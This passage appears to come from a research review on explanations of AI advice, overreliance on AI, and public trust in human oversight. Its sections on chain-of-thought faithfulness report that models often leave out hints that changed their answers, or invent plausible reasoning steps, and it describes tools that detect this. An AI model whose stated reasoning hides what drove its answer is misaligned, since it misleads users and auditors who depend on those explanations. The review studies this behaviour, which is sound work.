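The most surprising result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was too high. People who could see the calculation had the information to spot the error, yet they corrected the prediction less than people given a black-box model. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average.

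The researchers suspected that the details of the model had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the disadvantage of the readable model essentially disappeared. People with a readable model also corrected its mistakes better in the third experiment, where they made their own estimates before they saw the model.

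These findings qualify Rudin's case for readable models. A readable model gives people a chance to find its faults, but an auditor who studies it for a week is more likely to find them than a member of the public who is using it to price twelve apartments.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, compared explanations with a simple score showing how likely the AI was to be right. Participants used census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered by themselves and then chose between their own answer and the AI's.

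In the first experiment, 36 of the 72 participants saw confidence scores. They chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, whereas people without scores chose it about equally often at every level. So the scores helped people judge when to rely on the AI. In a second experiment, nine people instead saw a chart of how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had contributed to the prediction. They were no more selective than people who saw neither charts nor scores, but this result is weak evidence by itself because the group was so small.

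Even the confidence scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for the participants, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. A low score can warn people that the AI's advice is doubtful, but the warning helps most when they have a better basis for their decision.

Bansal and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. The tasks were to decide whether beer reviews were positive or negative, to do the same for book reviews, and to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for the logic questions.

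On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more willing to accept it, which tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong.

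Poor explanations were probably not the only cause. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in the reviews by hand, and these explanations did not significantly improve accuracy either.

The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the AI's wrong answers raised accuracy by about 5%. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and may have learned to ignore the AI after seeing a few. If so, explanations are least likely to mislead people who could have done the task without the AI.

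Bansal and colleagues' results also affect how to interpret Haag's average. Some people in Haag's comparison groups saw confidence scores with the predictions, so explanations had less to add.

### Why explanations don't expose mistakes

People may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely analyse each explanation, because this takes effort, and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is worth following. This would help explain why even empty explanations can raise trust.

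*Unveiling the hidden layer*, by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, reports a 2026 experiment that looked for this effect in people's decisions. The researchers asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars cost more than $15,000, and showed about half of them a chart of the features behind the AI's answer. They altered some of the inputs so that the AI was wrong half the time.

People who found the AI more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. People with either belief were more likely to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. But when the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, people who found the AI more transparent made this mistake less often. An explanation might therefore help people recognise a bad answer but also make them less likely to check for one.

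This account is only partly established. The researchers assigned explanations at random, but they could not assign beliefs, so the links between beliefs and mistakes are only correlations. Seeing explanations correlated weakly (0.105) with switching to wrong answers, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students up to 16 visual puzzles, each with a missing panel to choose. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heat map of the parts of the puzzle that influenced the AI or a written rationale.

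| When the students answered | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate, but they became more confident only after seeing the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation also did not help them catch the AI's mistakes, since about 34% of their answers were right both before and after they saw it when the AI was wrong.

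Cohen and colleagues then divided 100 other students into five groups. Students without help solved 25% of the puzzles, and the groups that saw the AI's answer solved between 54% and 61%. Adding a heat map, a written rationale or the probability of each option made no significant difference. But with 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Explanations may not always raise people's confidence. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a 2020 experiment with about 300 people, found that AI advice raised confidence slightly but found no evidence that explanations raised it further.

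People may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Suppose a credit model is wrong in 5% of cases and a loan officer needs four minutes to check each one. She will spend 80 minutes on average for every mistake she finds, even if she never misses one. If her bank judges her by how many files she finishes, she has good reason not to check. An explanation that let her check each case in one minute would reduce that average to 20 minutes.

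In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos et al. (2022) had people solve mazes with an AI's help and varied the effort and rewards of checking its advice. On harder mazes, people used the explanations and overrelied on the AI less than when they saw only its predictions. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and relied on the AI too much. A larger bonus for doing the task well also reduced overreliance. People were willing to give up some of their pay for an AI with clearer explanations.

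These results suggest that overreliance is partly a choice, and that an organisation can change it by changing what people gain from being careful. They may also account for some of the earlier failures, since an explanation saves little effort when the task is easy and none when it is as hard to follow as the task itself.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only when they make the AI's answer easier to verify. A line drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. An explanation that has no bearing on whether the answer is right doesn't help people catch mistakes, even if it takes no effort to read.

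Most explanations of a credit score don't show a loan officer whether the applicant would default. "Missed payments: minus 70 points" shows only what lowered the score, and a counterfactual shows only how the model would respond to different data. Examples of similar borrowers are more useful. If seven of the 20 most similar borrowers defaulted, the officer has some evidence from real loans, although she still can't tell whether this applicant would default.

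Any of these explanations can still help someone who has information the model lacks. For example, an officer who knows that the missed payments belong to another customer can reject the score with confidence. If the argument is right, explanations should work best when they point to a fact that people can check.

One result from Cohen and colleagues fits this prediction. A language model's written rationales raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5% on logic questions, where a reader can test an argument against the text.

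### Making people check

Hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt doctors' snap judgements. Buçinca and colleagues applied the same approach, called cognitive forcing, to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. Some people saw the suggestions immediately, while others met one of three obstacles:

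- They had to choose a replacement themselves before they saw the AI's suggestions, and could then change their answer.
- They had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestions.
- They saw the suggestions only if they clicked a button to ask for them.

The obstacles significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better on their own. People also least liked and trusted the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that judged the designs by reported trust would have chosen less effective ones.

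On average, the obstacles helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. A bank that adopted them might improve the work of its most careful officers without doing much for the careless ones. A 30-second delay on each file would also take half an hour a day from an officer who handles 60 files. And the bank would need to make sure that its officers still accepted good advice, because an obstacle that made them reject good and bad advice alike would also reduce overreliance.

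In 2023, Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, in which decision aids would give people evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one and explaining why. A loan officer might see that a steady job supports approval and that two missed payments count against it. With no recommendation to defer to, she would have to weigh the evidence herself.

Bansal and colleagues' experiment partly tests this idea, because some participants saw evidence for both the AI's preferred answer and the alternative. In another version, people saw both sides only when the AI was unsure. This made them less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but they still had to work out the right answer, and their accuracy didn't significantly improve.

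The participants still saw a recommendation, so this was not a full test of Miller's proposal. Replacing a model's recommendation with a list of evidence, as he proposes, could easily make the officer's decisions worse if the model is right 95% of the time and she is right 80% of the time. The proposal is more attractive when the person knows things that the model doesn't, or when the decision depends on values as well as facts.

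### Warning people about a model's limits

Developers can also tell people in advance how a model might fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, using an AI that assesses skin images for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They recruited 418 UK adults, roughly representative of the population in age, sex and region. Each person saw the AI's assessments of 15 images. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a heat map. Participants then rated how much they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy.

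Beforehand, the researchers gave five groups different introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two examples each, in which the AI was confident both times, unsure both times, or confident once and unsure once. The fifth group saw one confident and one unsure example, plus a warning showing that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could change the AI's prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same.

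People who saw examples and received the warning reported average trust of about 73 out of 100, compared with 67 among people who got neither. The examples could also explain that gap, so a fairer comparison is with people who saw one confident and one unsure example but no warning. Their average was about 71, and the two-point difference could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the warning itself raised or lowered trust.

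People also did not get better at matching their trust to the AI's performance over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because the researchers did not tell them which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introductions. Each person saw one of five sets of images, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust and the AI's performance, and the introductions added about 3%.

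The way the researchers measured this gap may explain part of the result. If everyone's trust stayed at 70 while the AI was correct on 70% of one set and 90% of another, the gap would be zero for the first set and 20 points for the second, even though nobody had noticed a difference. The choice of set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust alone.

The participants also rated the predictions without having to act on them. Someone worried about a mole has to decide whether to see a doctor, and a trust rating can't show whether the warning would have stopped her from relying on a wrong prediction and staying home.

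## Do explanations written by language models inform users or persuade them?

They do both. A written explanation usually makes people more willing to accept an answer, which helps when the answer is right. The explanation rarely helps them reject a wrong answer unless it gives them something to check, such as a source or a visible contradiction. The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer, which matters to anyone who wants to know why a decision went against them.

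### Diagnosing skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from an AI classifier, which was right about ten and wrong about two. Everyone saw the classifier's prediction and confidence. The researchers randomly assigned some people to also see a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images.

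| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation strengthened the AI's influence for better and for worse, and written explanations did so most. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, then

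advantage of written explanations = 4.8 × *p* − 6.5 × (1 − *p*)

With 10 of 12 predictions right, the advantage is 2.9 points. It falls to zero when *p* is 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. Below that, people would do better with the prediction alone, if the effects stayed the same.

By then, however, the AI would be doing harm in either format. The same figures imply that people with written explanations would do better without the AI once it was right less than about 61% of the time, and people with bare predictions once it was right less than about 63% of the time. The effects would probably change as its accuracy fell, because people who noticed frequent mistakes would follow the AI less.

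The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, whereas missing a melanoma is much worse than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from recognising harmless moles, so a gain in average accuracy doesn't show that patients would be better off. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. The extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.035).

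GPT-4V rarely invented features. More often, it cited warning signs that were ambiguous or only partly present in the image. When the classifier mistook a harmless but unusual mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person had no obvious reason to object. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4V may also have encouraged a confident tone.

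### Why physicians reacted differently

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answers were right 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by about 26 percentage points and a written explanation by about 18, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever the format. Written explanations did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

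According to Xu, the difference arises because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people may use the same explanation to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the physicians also had much less accuracy to lose. Lay people started at about 70% accuracy, so wrong advice could turn many right answers into wrong ones. Physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could lose at most 11.5 percentage points, even if they followed every wrong prediction. Some of their apparent resilience may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task.

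Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also reports that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence for the role of experience.

Half the participants in each group gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer first and then reconsidered the case with the AI hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, but it may have affected how much people deferred. Xu and colleagues called people "deferential" if they were right only on cases where the AI was right. Seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential people by about 8 percentage points among lay people, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who saw written explanations.

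The measure is crude, because each lay person saw only two wrong predictions and might have misjudged both images without help. This also makes it harder to interpret the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (66% against 73%), since people who are worse at the task are more likely to misjudge those two images anyway.

### A better result with radiologists

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (April 2026), reported a result more favourable to written explanations. In the trial, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's output as either a standard answer with one diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

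The standard answer raised accuracy by 5.0 points compared with no help, and the list raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. The step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 points, which is 7.2 more than the standard answer (95% interval for the difference, 0.3 to 14.2).

However, asking GPT-4 to explain itself step by step also changed its diagnoses. The step-by-step outputs were correct in about 80% of cases (16 of 20) and the standard answers in about 75% (15 of 20). Radiologists followed roughly nine in ten correct diagnoses, so one more correct diagnosis could raise their average accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

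Spitzer and colleagues examined this problem in two ways. First, they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were correct, and the step-by-step group still did better than the standard group (p = 0.016). Second, they looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On these, radiologists scored 94% with step-by-step explanations and 90% with standard answers, a difference that was not significant. But these cases were fairly easy (radiologists without help got 78% of them right), so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. The advantage of step-by-step explanations may be real, but its size is uncertain.

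The cause of the gap is also unclear. The standard answers, too, could mention findings that supported the diagnosis, and they averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step explanations. When the researchers adjusted for the length of the outputs, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time the radiologists took, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

Spitzer and colleagues think step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the list's first choice 80% of the time, the step-by-step diagnosis 30.4% of the time and the standard answer 30.6% of the time. They also accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%), so they don't seem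 to have relied much on the quality of the reasoning.

The two studies are compatible because a radiologist can compare a sentence about a scan with the scan itself, whereas most lay people can't tell whether a mole's border is irregular enough to matter. Both studies used GPT-4 models that have since been replaced. If a newer model is right more often, its explanations will have a better average effect, as in the calculation for lay people. But its remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, and neither study can show how people would respond to them.

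### Do more persuasive explanations work better?

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues varied how persuasive explanations were in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026). Each of 320 people made 20 predictions, either about whether someone earned more than a certain income or about whether a student would pass a course. They saw GPT-4o's prediction by itself or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

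People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but they were no more accurate. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance any further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Language models can apparently persuade people without being instructed to.

Participants' accuracy stayed about the same, although GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time and following it more often should have helped a little. After seeing these results, the researchers looked for a reason and found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling when to follow it. These findings are exploratory and need a new experiment to confirm them.

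*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) used a more recent model, GPT-5.1, to assess whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. The 240 participants decided whether they agreed with its assessment. Written explanations didn't help them reject wrong advice, but raised their acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%.

The same experiment also showed some people GPT-5.1's separate verdicts on the car's photographs and on its specifications, alongside its overall verdict. Showing the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice by about five points and reduced overriding of wrong advice by about six. People followed the overall advice more when the two verdicts agreed. They saw the agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed.

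### What people make of reasoning traces

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (May 2026) compared reasoning traces, the working text that a model generates before its answer, with explanations written afterwards. They gave high school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most participants couldn't solve themselves. Each person judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 were right, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong.

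| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was as large as it was for people who saw arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the arguments for and against help people tell the difference, but their figures for traces don't show this.

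The one-sided arguments fit the paper's conclusion a little better, because they increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. People shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which is encouraging for Tim Miller's proposal to show people the evidence on each side. But each group had only 25 people, so each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, and a difference of seven or eight points could easily be due to chance.

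People's opinions of the traces were a poor guide to whether the answers were correct. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, 67% of their judgements were correct. A confusing trace may have been a useful warning, because most answers with traces that people found unhelpful were wrong.

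### Sources and visible contradictions

If explanations mainly help people who can check them, adding links to sources should affect how much they help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 308 American adults answer factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers used real AI products to prepare the chatbot's responses in advance, so they could control whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

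| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they agreed with wrong answers more than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by six points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by ten. Most of that reduction disappeared when an explanation accompanied the sources.

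Explanations also made people more confident in both right and wrong answers, and less likely to want to ask more. For wrong answers without sources, the reported likelihood of asking a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28% when Theta gave an explanation. Users who are satisfied with a wrong answer have less reason to ask the question that would reveal the mistake.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. In written responses, 45 people said they had rejected Theta's answer because the sources contradicted it. Others took the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. That could be dangerous outside the experiment, because Kim and colleagues' sources were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, while some AI products cite pages that are irrelevant or don't exist. Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations also suggest that chatbots rarely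 provide sources at all.

People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%). In one contradictory explanation, Theta wrongly said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. However, only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction. The researchers found these contradictions rather than inserting them at random, so something else about those questions could explain part of the difference.

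*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested citations that point to a calculation instead of a web page. The study's system analyses records of visitors to an online shop. If it says 31% of shoppers abandoned their carts, a user can hover over the number to see which visitors the system counted and what it subtracted.

In one of two experiments published in November, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the claims were wrong. One was that the United States had "over 2,000 times" as many visits as Colombia, but the system had calculated 1,844 times as many.

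| What people saw | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Claim and computer code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Claim and citation | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Citations raised belief in correct claims and greatly reduced belief in wrong ones. But the system also marked each wrong claim, and the number that contradicted it, in red. Much of the effect may come from this marking, which requires a checker that can already identify the mistakes, and a lender with such a checker would not need a loan officer to find a credit model's mistakes.

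The computer code is therefore a better test of what people can find for themselves. More than half of the people who saw it were beginners or had no coding experience, but as a group they rated wrong claims much lower than people who saw only the claim did. They ended up unsure about the wrong claims rather than rejecting them. The experiment measured people's beliefs, so it can't show whether they would have made better decisions.

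### Testing whether a stated reason drove the answer

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after seeing the answer, so those arguments weren't a record of how DeepSeek R1 reached it.

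An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to how the model reached its answer for every purpose. A student who wants to know whether a physics answer is right can check the argument for it, whatever produced the answer. But a refused loan applicant who wants to know what counted against her needs a faithful explanation.

Readers usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, so researchers test models by changing something and observing the answer. The most common test uses a hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes one version:

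1. Researchers ask a model a question, and it gives a wrong answer.
2. They ask again, adding a remark that the user thinks the answer is C, which is correct, but isn't sure.
3. The model now answers C, which suggests that the hint changed its answer.
4. They read the model's reasoning. If it presents C as the result of its own working and never mentions the hint, they count the reasoning as unfaithful.

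Turpin and colleagues used tests of this kind in 2023 and found that models often justified an answer without mentioning the cue that had influenced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on reasoning models, which work through problems at length before answering. When these models relied on a hint, their explanations mentioned it less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), which also notes that reasoning models' explanations are still more faithful than those of other models.

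A hint test detects when a model leaves out one reason that researchers planted. It doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is false, or how often a model leaves out reasons when nobody has planted any. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, some switches to the hinted answer will be unrelated to the hint.

Other researchers edit the reasoning itself. Suppose a model correctly totals an applicant's points as 540 in its trace, and a researcher changes the total to 640 before the model continues. If the model still refuses the loan because the score is below 600, its decision didn't depend on the total in its trace. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes early tests of this kind, in which models varied widely in how much they used their reasoning, and larger, more capable models seemed to use it less. It also reports later evidence that models depend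 on their traces more when a problem requires more computation and when developers have trained them specifically to reason.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of single steps in September. They stopped a model just before a step, let it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same from just after the step:

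importance of a step = chance of the same answer after it − chance of the same answer before it

In one geometry problem, the model twice considered whether it had made a mistake, and the two steps looked almost equally important on the page. The first did not change the chance of the final answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The better models were more accurate than a simple baseline, but well below what was possible. Training a model for the task helped a lot with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one. The traces came from small models solving maths problems, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. But they suggest that a person who reads a trace carefully can still misjudge which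 parts mattered.

Important steps were also less common on easy problems. This fits the finding cited by Du and colleagues that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. The pattern is a problem for explanations of simple decisions, because a model that can assess a loan application without working through it may write several paragraphs that have no effect on the result.

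### Looking inside the model

The newest methods compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced it. When Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found cases where the model had been given an answer and made up plausible steps leading to it, with no sign of this in the text.

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a hint. The classifiers were as accurate before the model had written any reasoning as a language model that read the whole trace, and they were more accurate once the reasoning was finished. Evidence of the hint's influence was therefore inside the model from the start, and reading the trace was not the best way to find it.

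*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduced VERITAS, a method that follows this activity as the model writes. For each word or part of a word, it translates the activity in the model's successive layers into readable terms. A classifier then uses these records to detect where the written reasoning does not match the computation. The method worked across different datasets and types of model. An auditor with access to a bank's model could use a tool like this, but an applicant who sees only the final letter could not.

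### The extra gap in a summary

Palod and colleagues report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show most users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning trace rather than the raw trace. A summary can be unfaithful because the trace left out what drove the answer, or because the summary left out part of the trace.

Suppose a credit model relies on the applicant's postcode in 100 decisions and its trace shows this in 20 of them. If the summaries keep that detail in 14 of the 20, readers will learn about the postcode in only 14 of the 100 decisions. A summary might well drop it, since a single remark about a postcode can look minor in a long trace. It might also drop false starts and expressions of doubt, which could have helped the reader see that the answer was unreliable.

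Even an accurate summary of an unfaithful trace would mislead the applicant, so a test of the raw trace can't show that the summary is faithful. A developer could apply the hint test to the summary itself by checking whether it mentions the hint when the hint has changed the answer.

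## Does human oversight raise trust, and does it deserve it?

Most people can't test whether an AI's stated reasons are the real ones, so they depend on someone else to check the system. Experiments suggest that human review makes people somewhat more willing to accept AI decisions, though accuracy and the chance to appeal can matter more to them. Human review often doesn't deserve this trust. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the review makes the results worse on average.

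### Choosing between permit systems

Polls let people ask for oversight without giving anything up. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, made people choose, using a method called a conjoint experiment:

1. Researchers describe two versions of a system side by side. Each version has several features, such as its accuracy and whether people can appeal.
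2. A computer sets each feature at random, independently of the others.
3. The participant picks the version she prefers, and then sees a new pair.
4. The researchers compare how often people picked versions with and without each feature.

Random assignment averages out the effects of the other features. Suppose people pick 55% of the systems that allow an appeal and 45% of those that don't. Removing the appeal then lowers a system's chance of being picked by 10 percentage points on average.

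The study recruited 2,143 UK residents in December 2019 and asked them to choose between AI-assisted systems for deciding applications for work visas and parking permits. For parking permits, some people read that officials had little discretion over who got one, and the others read that officials had a lot. The table shows how much each change altered a system's chance of being picked, in percentage points.

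| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| The algorithm is 99% accurate instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No appeal is possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Information about the algorithm is unavailable | −3 | −5 | −3 |

Of the three effects of human involvement, only the one for visas meets the usual standard of statistical significance. The effect of greater accuracy was at least four times as large, and that of losing the right to appeal was at least twice as large. Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make up for faults such as low accuracy or high cost, but found little evidence that it did.

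When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people slightly preferred systems in which humans made only 25% of the decision, perhaps because they worried that officials would play favourites.

The experiment may understate how much people value a human presence. Even in the version with no human input, an administrator was described as processing the application, with the computer making "100% of the decision". A system with no administrator might have been less popular. People might also respond more strongly to a concrete promise, such as that an official will read every refusal, than to being told that an official makes 75% of a decision, which is hard to picture.

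### The effect of a stated overseer

Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, found a larger effect. They gave 294 Americans short descriptions of government decisions made by a computer program, such as which potholes to fix or which prisoners to release on parole, and asked them to rate how legitimate each decision was from −100 to +100. Each description gave an error rate between 10% and 50%.

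| What the description said about oversight | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The organisation neither notifies citizens nor provides oversight | −26.4 |
| It notifies citizens that a computer program makes the decision | −3.9 |
| It hires a professional to oversee the decision | +8.9 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows exaggerates the value of oversight, because the top description also suggests secrecy. A fairer comparison is between notification and a human overseer. After adjusting for the other features, Waldman and Martin estimated this difference at 11 points. It was about 19 points for parole decisions but only 2 for potholes, and the pothole difference could be due to chance.

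An increase of ten percentage points in the error rate lowered the legitimacy rating by about 11 points. Mentioning an overseer therefore raised the rating about as much as removing one error in every ten decisions would, even though the descriptions gave the error rate separately and it was just as high with an overseer as without one. The descriptions didn't say whether the overseer could change a decision. In the full list of wordings, the overseer was a "privacy professional", who would have no obvious expertise in parole.

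Laux and colleagues warned of this problem when they said that a human in the loop might reassure people without affecting the outcome. The claim that trust needs oversight can mean that oversight causes trust (the causal reading) or that it justifies trust (the epistemic reading). Here the overseer raised trust but gave people little reason to feel reassured.

One experiment recorded choices and the other judgments of legitimacy, so neither measured trust directly. But other research also finds that people want humans to keep the final say. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* reports three British studies in which people wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or experts, and preferred it to give advice. A 2025 review by Biały and colleagues likewise found more support for AI where people saw it as adding to human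 abilities, as in medical diagnosis, than where it seemed to replace human judgement. That comparison is less clear-cut, because the uses people disliked, such as surveillance, also threaten their liberties.

### A little control goes a long way

The people in these studies judged systems that someone else would run. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) studied people who use an algorithm themselves. Participants were asked to forecast students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could rely on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model that they knew was imperfect.

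When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 73% did. In another experiment, about as many people chose the model when the limit was two percentiles as when it was ten, so people seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much.

An adjustment of two percentiles can hardly correct a bad forecast. The control still improved people's forecasts, because it persuaded them to use a model that forecast better than they did. If the model had been worse than they were, the same small amount of control could have led them to accept bad forecasts. A bank that lets its loan officers change a credit score by five points might therefore win their cooperation without giving them any real power to correct a bad score.

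### The case against relying on overseers

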